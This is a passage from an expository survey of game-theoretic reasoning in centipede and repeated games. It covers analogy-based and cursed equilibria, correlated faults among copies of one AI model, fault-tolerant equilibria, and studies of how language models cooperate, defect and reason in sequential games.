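Players can also go wrong by using coarse statistics about their opponents. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, argues that people in complex environments face too many situations to learn about each one separately, so they are more likely to rely on aggregate statistics. In his *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2005), players group an opponent's nodes into classes, learn the opponent's average behaviour in each class, and choose their best reply as if the opponent behaved that way at every node in the class.

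Suppose player 1 groups nodes 2 and 4 of the reference game into one class, and player 2 always passes at node 2 and takes at node 4. Player 2 then passes half the time across the two nodes, so player 1 expects a pass at node 4 with probability 1/2. Player 1 therefore expects 36 from passing at node 3 and passes, but it gets only 8, when it could have taken 16. Since player 1 always passes, player 2's best reply is still to pass at node 2 and take at node 4, so the average stays at one half. More data won't correct the mistake unless player 1 starts recording the two nodes separately.

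Play then runs to the last node in every game. Taking at once can also be an equilibrium, because players who never let the game continue get no evidence about later nodes.

*Modelling Equilibrium Play As Governed by Analogy and Limited Foresight* combines this kind of grouping with short lookahead. Players in its model treat decisions as alike if the available actions are the same and the parts of the game they can foresee look similar. In a long centipede game, they could treat all the early nodes alike and notice a difference only near the end.

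He and Libgober ask whether agents who average in this way would survive competition with agents who have correct beliefs. In their centipede game, the total payoff grows by a fixed amount with each pass. They focus on the equilibrium in which averaging agents pass at every node except the last. Agents with correct beliefs take immediately against each other, but against an averaging agent they wait until one of the last two nodes to take.

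Applied to the reference game, with roles assigned at random, this gives the following average payoffs:

| | Against correct beliefs | Against an averaging agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with correct beliefs | 2.5 | 24 |
| Averaging agent | 6 | 20 |

Each kind of agent does better when it is rare, and the two earn the same when about 47 percent of the population are averaging agents. In He and Libgober's own game, the stable share is always above half and rises with the length of the game and the growth of the payoffs. It disappears in a more competitive version where a player gets nothing whenever the opponent takes. Competition alone may therefore not remove this error if operators keep whichever AI agents earn the most.

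### Missing what a move reveals

Cursed players predict how often opponents make each move but neglect how those moves depend on the opponents' private information. The idea comes from Eyster and Rabin's work on simultaneous games, where it explains why people bid too much in auctions. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) shows that a fully cursed player reasons correctly, but about a mistaken version of the game in which payoffs don't depend on what opponents privately know. It also reports an experiment in which people bid against their own past behaviour, copied by computer players. The results suggest that the error isn't a literal false belief about opponents.

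*Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2025) extends the concept to games with several stages. The reference game has no private information for players to neglect, so player 1 takes at once. The concept changes the prediction when player 2 may be a faulty type that always passes, and only player 2 knows whether it is.

With ordinary players, a fault probability above 1/49 was enough to make player 1 pass at node 1, because a healthy player 2 could pass at node 2 to look faulty. A fully cursed player 1 infers nothing about the fault from that pass. If the fault probability is 5 percent, player 1 still expects a 5 percent chance of a pass at node 4, so it takes at node 3. A healthy player 2 then has no reason to imitate the fault, so it takes at node 2. Player 1 should therefore take at node 1 unless the fault probability is above 1/7. Here, player 1's failure to learn from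 player 2's moves makes the backward induction prediction hold at higher fault probabilities.

This result depends on which events players fail to learn from. Cohen and Li's *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a rival concept in which players learn from events they have observed but neglect what hypothetical events would reveal. After seeing player 2 pass at node 2, player 1 would suspect a fault, so player 2 could again gain by imitating a faulty player.

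### How deeply language models reason

Researchers usually measure a language model's depth of reasoning with a beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick 50 on average, level-1 players pick 33, level-2 players pick 22, and the numbers approach the equilibrium of 0 as the level rises. When Lee and Kader tested six models in 2024, most reasoned less deeply than people. The exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, which usually reasoned more deeply.

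In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo concludes in this working draft that a model's size determines its level, which stays fixed during a game. In the beauty contest, larger models generally guessed lower, but the 3-billion and 32-billion models were exceptions. The largest model answered 44.4 at every temperature. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from the highest possible number instead of from 50, where the usual scale starts. If so, its answer can't be placed on that scale.

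Teo also had the models play a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. In each round, players received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them in a common pot, which paid every player 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. People in the comparison data contributed about 0.9 tokens less with each round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known last round. But when the prompt identified the last round, the model kept contributing as before at four of the five temperatures.

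Teo takes this as evidence that the models don't use backward induction within a game. But keeping a token in the last round is more profitable whatever the others do, so even a level-1 player who cared only about its own tokens would contribute nothing in that round. The models may have kept contributing because training made them cooperative. Instruction-tuned versions did start with higher contributions than versions without instruction tuning. Teo also notes that stronger models in another benchmark defect in the last round, so the finding may not extend beyond the model sizes tested.

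In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) separated a model's reasoning ability from its expectations about its opponent. They tested eight models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in three simultaneous-move games. One game used a payoff table invented for the study, so that the models could not rely on having read about it.

When the researchers specified the opponent's level, most models could find the best reply even at fairly deep levels. Many of their failures in the beauty contest were arithmetic errors. When the models were free to choose a level, six of the eight most often stopped at level 3 or 4, although most could go further. Their depth also depended on the opponent. Against humans, o3 most often reasoned to level 2, but against another language model it played the equilibrium. All eight models usually played the equilibrium when told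 they were playing against themselves.

These models therefore often stopped early because they expected the opponent to do so. If this carried over to the reference game, o3 as player 1 would pass at node 1 against a human and take there against another language model. But neither study included a centipede game, and working out a sequence of moves may be harder or easier than working out a chain of guesses.

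### Telling limited depth from noise

Changing the length of the game is one way to find out why an agent passes. If we add two nodes to the reference game and keep doubling the pots, level-k players take two nodes later, because they still reason from the end. A level-4 player 1, who took at node 1 in the reference game, now passes there and takes at node 3. Quantal response equilibrium predicts almost no change at the first four nodes.

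The ending can also be simplified without changing the backward solution. Suppose the game ends if player 1 passes at node 3, with the payoffs player 2 would have chosen at node 4 (8 for player 1 and 32 for player 2). This leaves one fewer step to work out, so a level-3 player 1 now takes at node 1.

The table shows player 1's move at node 1 in each version. In the last row, player 1 is healthy but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that player 2 always passes.

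| Player 1 | Reference game | Two nodes added | Node 4 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | Passes | Passes | Takes |
| Level 4 | Takes | Passes | Takes |
| Quantal response, *L* = 0.3 | Passes 73% of the time | Passes 73% of the time | Passes 71% of the time |
| Suspects a fault | Passes | Passes | Takes |

McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move game, which the noise model fitted badly, allows a rough version of the first test. If only the distance from the end mattered, the rate of taking at node 3 of that game should be close to the 7 percent observed at node 1 of the four-move game. If only the payoffs from taking mattered, it should be close to the 65 percent observed at node 3 of the four-move game. The actual rate was 21 percent, which is closer to 7 percent.

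But the level-3 player and the player who suspects a fault behave identically in all three versions, so an operator can't use either change to distinguish shallow reasoning from doubt about the opponent. The operator could instead tell player 1 that player 2 is a program that follows the backward solution without error. An agent that passed only out of suspicion should then take at node 1, while an agent that can't work out the solution may still pass.

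## Faults shared by copies and faults of unknown form

The earlier calculations with faulty types assumed that the agents' faults were independent. But *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single adversarial prompt or unfamiliar situation can make all agents built on the same model fail together. It adds that most systems use one model for all their agents, because using different models takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation.

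### One fault in both agents

Suppose the players of the reference game are copies of one program, and a fault affects both or neither. With probability *p*, both are faulty and always pass. Otherwise both are healthy, and each knows that if it is healthy, the other is too.

At node 3, a healthy player 1 knows that player 2 is healthy and will take at node 4, so player 1 takes. By the same reasoning, player 2 takes at node 2 and player 1 takes at node 1. This is true however common the fault is, even if it affects 90 percent of pairs, because a healthy agent never meets a faulty one. A healthy player 2 also can't gain by imitating the fault, because a healthy player 1 knows that player 2 doesn't have it.

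The game therefore ends either immediately, with payoffs of 4 and 1, or after four passes, with payoffs of 64 and 16. With independent faults, a healthy player 1 always passes at node 1 when *p* is above 1/49. The table shows the percentage chance of each ending when each agent is faulty with probability *p*.

| Ending | Shared, 1% | Independent, 1% | Shared, 5% | Independent, 5% | Shared, 20% | Independent, 20% |
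|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at node 1 | 99 | 93 | 95 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Player 2 takes at node 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 takes at node 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 takes at node 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 | 80 |
| Player 2 passes at node 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.7 | 20 | 20 |

When *p* is 5 percent, player 1 averages about 7 in both cases. Player 2 averages 7.9 with independent faults but only 1.75 with a shared one, because it can no longer profit from player 1's doubts.

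An agent doesn't have to test itself to reason this way. If the fault replaces the agent's decision rule, the rule runs only when the agent is working correctly, so a designer can write it assuming there is no fault. But if the fault leaves the rule running and gives it wrong information, such as misread payoffs, that assumption could be false.

### Partly shared faults

Copies of one model may not always fail together, since they see different prompts and may sample their answers at random. Let *r* be the correlation between the two agents' faults, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Both agents are then faulty with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), so a healthy agent should expect the other to be faulty with probability *p*(1 − *r*).

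A healthy agent's choices depend only on the probability that the other agent is faulty, so the results for independent faults apply with *p*(1 − *r*) in place of *p*. Suppose each agent is faulty 5 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.40, a healthy agent faces a 3 percent risk that the other is faulty, and a healthy player 1 never takes at node 1. At 0.68, the risk is 1.6 percent, and a healthy player 1 takes there about 90 percent of the time. Healthy player 1 starts taking at node 1 when the correlation passes about 0.59. In the six-node version of the game, this threshold is about 0.94, because a smaller risk is enough to make player 1 pass.

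### How often language models make the same errors

The values 0.40 and 0.68 come from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which tested four small open models on questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. Errors correlated at 0.68 on average between separate runs of the same model and at 0.40 between different models. The same-model figure ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3.1 to 0.83 for Mistral.

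Copies differ partly because of random sampling. When Begin and colleagues raised Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54. Training on preferred answers raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, and by a similar amount in the 70-billion version. The questions target common misconceptions, which may have made the correlations higher than they would be on other tasks.

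Much larger comparisons also find shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even after allowing for those similarities.

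These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both models err on the same question. That frequency is what matters at a node with two moves, because only one move is wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often both models give the same wrong answer and compares this with the agreement expected from their error rates and from how tempting each question's wrong answers are.

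Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models judged which of two candidate answers was better. Their errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different providers and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model was only 0.07. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a mix of standard benchmarks and found error correlations of 0.53 within a provider's family and 0.46 between families. On a harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

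Correlations between the same companies' models can differ widely from task to task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, with 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. That study scored how far answers deviated from a standard on 62 tasks, so the two results measure different things, but they show that an operator can't assume a correlation from a benchmark will hold in a game.

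All of these studies also compare answers to the same question, whereas the players of the reference game face different decisions. A copy that misjudges the choice at node 3 may still choose correctly at node 4. An operator could start one copy at node 3, tell it that its opponent will certainly take at node 4, and start another copy at node 4 under otherwise matching conditions. If both copies passed more often than independent errors at their separate rates would produce, they would share a fault.

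### Correlated equilibrium

Agents without faults can also make correlated choices, for instance because they respond to related signals. Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 to describe such play. A mediator draws a combination of actions, one per player, from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

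In symbols, let *P*(*a*, *o*) be the probability that the mediator recommends action *a* to a player and actions *o* to the others, and let *u* be the player's payoff. For every recommended action *a* and alternative *b*, the condition is

Σ *P*(*a*, *o*) × [*u*(*b*, *o*) − *u*(*a*, *o*)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all possible actions *o* of the others. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so that a player's own recommendation reveals nothing about the others'.

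Correlation alone doesn't change the forecast for the reference game if we treat each complete plan as an action. The mediator can never tell both players to pass at every node, because player 2 would gain by taking at node 4. The rest of the argument works backward in the same way, so player 1 takes at node 1 in every correlated equilibrium.

### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

Real players may violate the conditions of correlated equilibrium, just as they fail to choose exact best replies. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) therefore replace the limit of zero on the expected gain from disobeying a recommendation with a non-negative number called the slack. In the main version, each action of each player has its own slack.

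Many distributions usually satisfy the relaxed conditions. The concept selects the one with the highest entropy, −Σ *P* log *P*, which comes closest to giving every combination of actions the same probability. The selected distribution is a correlated equilibrium if all the slacks are zero, and it makes all combinations equally likely if the slacks are large enough.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this gives exactly one prediction for any finite simultaneous-move game and any choice of slacks. At least one distribution always qualifies, because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium satisfies the conditions. The conditions are linear, so any mixture of two qualifying distributions also qualifies. A mixture of two different distributions has higher entropy than the average of their entropies, so two qualifying distributions can't tie for the maximum.

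#### The shared fault as a test

The concept allows correlated errors, so one might expect it to describe copies with a shared fault. Suppose 95 percent of pairs take at every node and 5 percent always pass. The only player who could gain by disobeying is player 2, who would get 16 more by taking at node 4 when told always to pass. That recommendation occurs 5 percent of the time, so this distribution needs a slack of 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 for it and zero for the rest.

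At those slacks, however, the distribution with the highest entropy is very different:

| Ending | Shared fault | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at node 1 | 95% | 27% |
| Player 2 takes at node 2 | 0% | 25.5% |
| Player 1 takes at node 3 | 0% | 25.5% |
| Player 2 takes at node 4 | 0% | 17% |
| Player 2 passes at node 4 | 5% | 5% |

Once both players sometimes pass to the end, the conditions also allow the game to end at the nodes in between, and maximising entropy spreads probability over those nodes. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a distribution is the prediction for some choice of slacks, it is also the prediction for the smallest slacks that permit it. So no choice of slacks can reproduce the shared fault.

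#### The data and the fit

Zhao and colleagues compared their concept with logit quantal response equilibrium, in which players' errors are independent and errors that lose more payoff are rarer. They took their human data from Selten and Chmura's earlier experiment, which used twelve two-player games with two actions per player. They collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six OpenAI models. They call these GPT-5.x models in the introduction, but in the appendix they list GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, each with its mini version.

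The table shows the average divergence between predicted and observed play, which is zero for a perfect fit.

| Players | Correlated version | Logit version |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| Two AI models | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| A person and an AI model (constructed) | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The correlated version reduced the average divergence by 57 percent for people but only 3 percent for AI models, and both concepts fitted AI models far worse than they fitted people. In further tests with AI models, the correlated version had the lower average divergence in six of seven two-player games with three to seven actions, and it did better for all 56 combinations of models in a three-player game.

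These results provide little evidence about shared faults. The AI models made one-shot decisions with no shared signal, history or information about which model they faced. Zhao and colleagues also assembled many of the pairs from decisions collected separately. Little in this set-up would make the two players' choices depend on each other, so the better fit for AI models may just reflect the correlated version's greater flexibility.

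In a two-player game with two actions each, that version has four adjustable slacks, while the logit version has one precision parameter. The observed distribution contains only three independent numbers, since its four probabilities sum to one. The comparisons also measure fit to the data used to choose the slacks, not success in predicting new play. But for people, a version with a single slack also did better than the logit version, at 0.0072 against 0.0093, so extra parameters don't explain all of the advantage.

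No people played against the AI models. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the frequencies of each side's actions, which makes the two sides independent by construction. The logit version also assumes independence, so its better fit in the last row is not evidence about real play between people and AI agents.

The correlated version can also predict poorly when play is highly concentrated. In one three-action game, pairs from the GPT-5 family chose the only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium 98 to 99 percent of the time. The logit version could come close to this, but the correlated version spread its prediction more widely. Play would be similarly concentrated among healthy copies that nearly always take at once.

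### Equilibrium when nothing is known about the fault

Every forecast so far depends on what the fault makes an agent do and how often it occurs. In *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002), the players know only that at most *k* of them are faulty, and a faulty player may do anything. Faulty players include those who make mistakes, those who are malicious and those whose preferences are unknown.

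In a *k*-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply no matter which *k* or fewer of the other players are faulty and no matter what those players do, as long as the rest follow their equilibrium strategies. When *k* is zero, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If all the other players might be faulty, each player needs a weakly dominant strategy, one that is never worse than any alternative.

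The reference game has two players, so allowing for even one faulty player requires weakly dominant strategies. Taking at every node is not weakly dominant for either player. If player 2 always passes, player 1 gets 4 by taking at node 1 but 64 by always passing. If player 1 always passes, player 2 gets 8 by taking at node 2 but 32 by waiting until node 4.

No other strategies pass the test either. Always passing is worse for player 1 if player 2 takes at node 2, and waiting is worse for player 2 if player 1 takes at node 3. The game therefore has no equilibrium that tolerates a fault of unknown form. Eliaz mainly studies how to design games that do have one, so an operator who can choose the rules may be able to avoid this problem.

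### Immunity and robustness

A player may care more about whether someone else's fault can hurt it than about whether its own strategy remains the best reply. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) call a set of strategies *t*-immune if no group of up to *t* players can lower the payoff of anyone outside the group by abandoning their strategies. In one of their examples, the file-sharing network Gnutella, sharing files seemed to bring users no benefit and some risk. Almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, but some shared files anyway. A protocol designer who assumed that everyone would follow the expected incentives would have been wrong about the users who shared.

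In the reference game, taking at every node is immune to one faulty player, meaning that neither player can lose from the other's fault, even if the faulty player is trying to cause harm. Player 1 takes at node 1 and gets 4, whatever player 2 would have done later. If player 1 is faulty and passes, player 2 takes at node 2 and gets 8 instead of 1.

By contrast, strategies in which both players always pass are not immune, because player 1's payoff falls from 64 to 2 if player 2 takes at node 2.

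Immunity alone is a weak requirement. If player 1 takes at once and player 2 plans always to pass, neither player's fault can hurt the other, but player 1 would do much better by passing. Abraham and colleagues therefore also define *k*-resilience, which means that no member of a coalition of up to *k* players can gain when the coalition changes its strategies. A 1-resilient set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

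Combining the two ideas gives (*k*, *t*)-robustness. *Computer Science and Game Theory* and *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) give a version in which the strategies must be *t*-immune and must remain *k*-resilient whatever up to *t* faulty players do. Taking at every node is 1-immune and 1-resilient but not (1, 1)-robust, because it is not the best reply when the other player always passes.

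An agent that can't estimate the chance of a fault can still choose by a general rule, but its choice depends on which rule it uses. If it maximises the lowest payoff it could get, it takes at every node, as backward induction predicts. At node 1, for instance, player 1 is certain to get 4 by taking but might get only 2 by passing.

An agent could instead minimise its largest possible regret, which is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff it could have got against the same opponent. Player 1's regret can reach 60 if it takes at once, 48 if it waits until node 3, but only 8 if it always passes. Player 2's can reach 24 if it takes at node 2, but only 4 if it waits until node 4. Under this rule, both players pass until player 2 takes at node 4. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) similarly describes a game in which "irrational" players who cooperate for a while do much better than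 players who follow the Nash equilibrium.

### Counting faulty agents

Guarantees against unknown faults are easier to get in larger groups. *Does Nash Envy Immunity* (2017) cites Gradwohl and Reingold's result that, in games with a special form, honest players' payoffs in a Nash equilibrium hardly change as long as the number of faulty players stays below a threshold. Eliaz proves that, with *n* ≥ 3 players, a designer can achieve any goal that meets two technical conditions if fewer than *n*/2 − 1 players are faulty. With ten players, this result covers up to three faulty ones.

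Such limits protect much less against shared faults. If each of ten agents is faulty in 5 percent of games, independently of the others, a limit of three faulty agents is exceeded about once in a thousand games. If all ten share a single fault that occurs in 5 percent of games, the limit is exceeded once in twenty games.

Correlations between pairs of agents don't determine the size of this risk. Chen proves that two groups of three or more models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members fail at once. In one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed together on 5.2 percent of the problems, while a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. The models all failed together on only 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain. An operator who relies on a limit should therefore count how often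 several agents fail in the same run.

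## What language-model agents do in sequential games

Many language models cooperate in the last round of a game even when they know it is the last. Doubts about the opponent can't explain this, because a player who wants only its own payoff does better by defecting in that round, whatever the opponent does. Experiments from 2026 show that models differ greatly in how they play such rounds, and that a new version of a model may play quite differently from the old one. It is harder to say whether the cooperation is an error.

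### The last round of a repeated game

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Each prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and the history so far, and labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's prompts for the prisoner's dilemma had left out the number of rounds.

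Affonso combined the results of ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, in percent.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
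| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 Nano's rate did not exceed 2.7 percent in any round. Affonso gives a typical final-round rate of 10 to 20 percent for people, citing Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel's 2018 study of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 was far above that range, and both Gemini models were below it.

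Opus 4.6 doesn't seem to have treated the last round as special. It cooperated in 40 of 72 games in round 9 and in 41 of 72 in round 10, the last. Its opponents were fixed programs, including tit-for-tat, one that always defected and one that chose at random. After the first round, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time when the opponent had cooperated in the previous round, but only 4.5 percent of the time when the opponent had defected. Most of its final-round defections were therefore probably retaliation, not attempts to profit from the end of the game.

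In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 and in none in round 10. Against tit-for-tat, defecting only in the last round is best. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 32 in total, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout. The models didn't know which program they faced, so cooperating early was a reasonable gamble. Only cooperation in the last round is clearly inconsistent with maximising one's own payoff.

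Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a rational player imitates tit-for-tat until the end is near. But the pattern alone doesn't show that Gemini planned its final defection, because an agent that didn't consider the ending until it arrived would behave the same way.

The estimates for the leading models are also imprecise, because Affonso ran each model only once against each program in each game. With 72 games, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 45 to 68 percent for Opus 4.6's final-round rate. Affonso also never ran these models against another language model.

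Combining the games causes another problem, because defection isn't the equilibrium move in all of them. In one game, players harvest from a shared resource, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70 units. If one of two players takes 35, the other's best reply is also to take 35, so restraint in the last round can be rational.

Affonso also included centipede games with six and ten nodes, but reports the results only as part of a combined score for strategic depth, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 across the models. Reasoning models scored higher than standard ones in all three pairs that Affonso compared.

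Results for one version of a model are a poor guide to how the next version will behave. Over all rounds of the cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent with Gemini 3.

### Known and unknown endings

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested whether models play differently when they know which round is the last. They had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against copies of themselves. In one treatment, they told the models that the game would last at least ten rounds, and in the other, that it would last exactly ten.

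All five models cooperated in every round when the ending was open. When the ending was known, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game but never earlier, and the other four still cooperated throughout.

GPT-5 thus took only the first step of backward induction, defecting in round 10 but not earlier. At the study's standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this strategy would earn 32 against a model that always cooperates, which would earn 27. Two copies of GPT-5 would earn 28 each. A copy that expected the other to defect in round 10 could earn 30 by also defecting in round 9. GPT-5 may not have expected its opponent to defect in round 10, since it had no particular reason to think it was playing a copy.

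Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models applied backward induction. The four that cooperated to the end did not take even its first step, much like the largest Qwen 2.5 model in Teo's public goods game.

The two studies got very different results for Llama 3.3. It cooperated in every round in Pal and colleagues' study, but in only about 20 percent of rounds in Affonso's. In Affonso's games, it cooperated more often after the opponent had defected (22 percent) than after the opponent had cooperated (14 percent), which fits no familiar strategy.

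The two studies used different opponents, mixes of games, prompts and sampling settings. Affonso shuffled the labels and the order of the options and sampled answers at a temperature of 1. Pal and colleagues labeled cooperation L and defection R and used settings that make answers nearly deterministic. Whatever caused the results to differ, neither study alone is a safe basis for calling Llama 3.3 cooperative or uncooperative.

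### A centipede game with two endings

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight language models with people in a six-node centipede game. The pot grows by the same amount with each pass instead of doubling, and the player who takes gets three-quarters of it. The game's two versions differ only in what happens if Player B passes at node 6. Both players get nothing in the zero-end version, and each gets 140 in the fair-end version.

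| Node | Who moves | Player A's payoff if the mover takes | Player B's payoff if the mover takes | Chance of a pass that justifies passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player A | 30 | 10 | 14% |
| 2 | Player B | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| 3 | Player A | 90 | 30 | 45% |
| 4 | Player B | 40 | 120 | 54% |
| 5 | Player A | 150 | 50 | none |
| 6 | Player B | 60 | 180 | – |

The last column shows the minimum probability of the opponent passing next that would justify a selfish mover in passing, assuming the mover would take on its following turn. This threshold is 1/7 at node 1, as in the reference game, and rises at later nodes. At node 5, no belief about the opponent justifies passing, because even the fair ending gives Player A only 140, while taking gives 150. At node 6, no later move remains, so Player B should take 180. A selfish player who passes at node 5 or 6 is mistaken about its own payoffs,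 not about the other player.

Saponara and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning. They asked about each node separately, describing the passes that had led there, and calculated the chance of taking from the probabilities each model gave the two possible answers.

GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 almost always took at most nodes, which is close to what backward induction prescribes. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game and started to take only in the second half of the zero-end game. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months after GPT-5.1, always took from node 3 onwards. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 were less likely to take when they moved as Player B.

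The models whose play looked most rational did not always understand the game. Saponara and colleagues gave the models a short comprehension test with questions such as how much Player B gets if the game ends at node 2. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4 Mini had less than a 23 percent chance of answering all the questions correctly, while the other five models had more than a 97 percent chance. Two of the three low scorers were among the models closest to the backward induction solution, but they are very unlikely to have derived it. A preference for the larger of two numbers would have been enough to produce their play.

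The human data came from an earlier experiment with 164 people in the zero-end game and 162 in the fair-end game. People's choices were much less predictable than the models'. Changing the ending affected people's choices but not those of most models. On average, a model's chance of taking at a node differed from the human rate by 32 percentage points in the zero-end game and 46 points in the fair-end game.

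#### Giving the models social preferences

Saponara and colleagues then gave the models social preferences taken from the human participants, who had each made six choices before the game about how to divide points between themselves and someone else. Psychologists summarise such choices as an angle called social value orientation. At 0 degrees, a person cares only about their own points, and at 45 degrees they care equally about the other person's. The prompt listed one participant's six choices and angle, with an instruction to act accordingly.

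The table shows the percentage chance of taking at each node, calculated from the curves that Saponara and colleagues fitted to all eight models together. An angle of 8 degrees counts as individualistic and 37 degrees as cooperative, and both were common among participants.

| Node | Zero-end, 8° | Zero-end, 37° | Fair-end, 8° | Fair-end, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 14 | 26 | 12 |
| 2 | 55 | 36 | 52 | 24 |
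| 3 | 74 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| 4 | 64 | 58 | 54 | 39 |
| 5 | 85 | 76 | 75 | 44 |
| 6 | 90 | 93 | 54 | 33 |

A more cooperative profile made the models less likely to take at every node except the last one in the zero-end game, where passing would leave both players with nothing. The models evidently connect social preferences with sensible moves.

These prompts brought the models closer to people, reducing the average difference to 24 points in the zero-end game and 28 in the fair-end game. But a program that flipped a coin at every node was still closer to human play in the zero-end game than all but two of the models. Most of these models would be poor predictors of how people will play, with or without a profile.

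### Offers that the other side can reject

In the ultimatum game, backward induction predicts that a selfish proposer will keep all or nearly all of the money. A generous offer doesn't show that the proposer failed to reason backwards, because the proposer may expect people to reject low offers. If a responder always accepts half the money but accepts a fifth of it only half the time, a selfish proposer expects to get 50 percent of the money by offering half and 40 percent by offering a fifth.

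The dictator game removes that motive, because the other player must accept whatever the first player decides. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten leading models in both games with varying amounts of money. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, a difference that Polachek and colleagues treat as the mark of strategic behaviour. The other five gave no sign of allowing for rejection. Four of the ten models were consistently more generous than people.

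Generosity in these games may be related to cooperation in the last round of a repeated game. Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game, around or above the human average of 40 percent. They demanded only 32 to 41 percent in a game where two players name their shares at the same time and get nothing if the total exceeds 100 percent. Even if both players demanded 41 percent, 18 percent would go unclaimed.

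Affonso nevertheless concludes that a model's willingness to cooperate is unrelated to how hard it bargains, because demands varied little between models with very different cooperation rates. The comparison uses games between pairs of language models, but the most cooperative models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, did not play in them, so it provides little evidence about those two.

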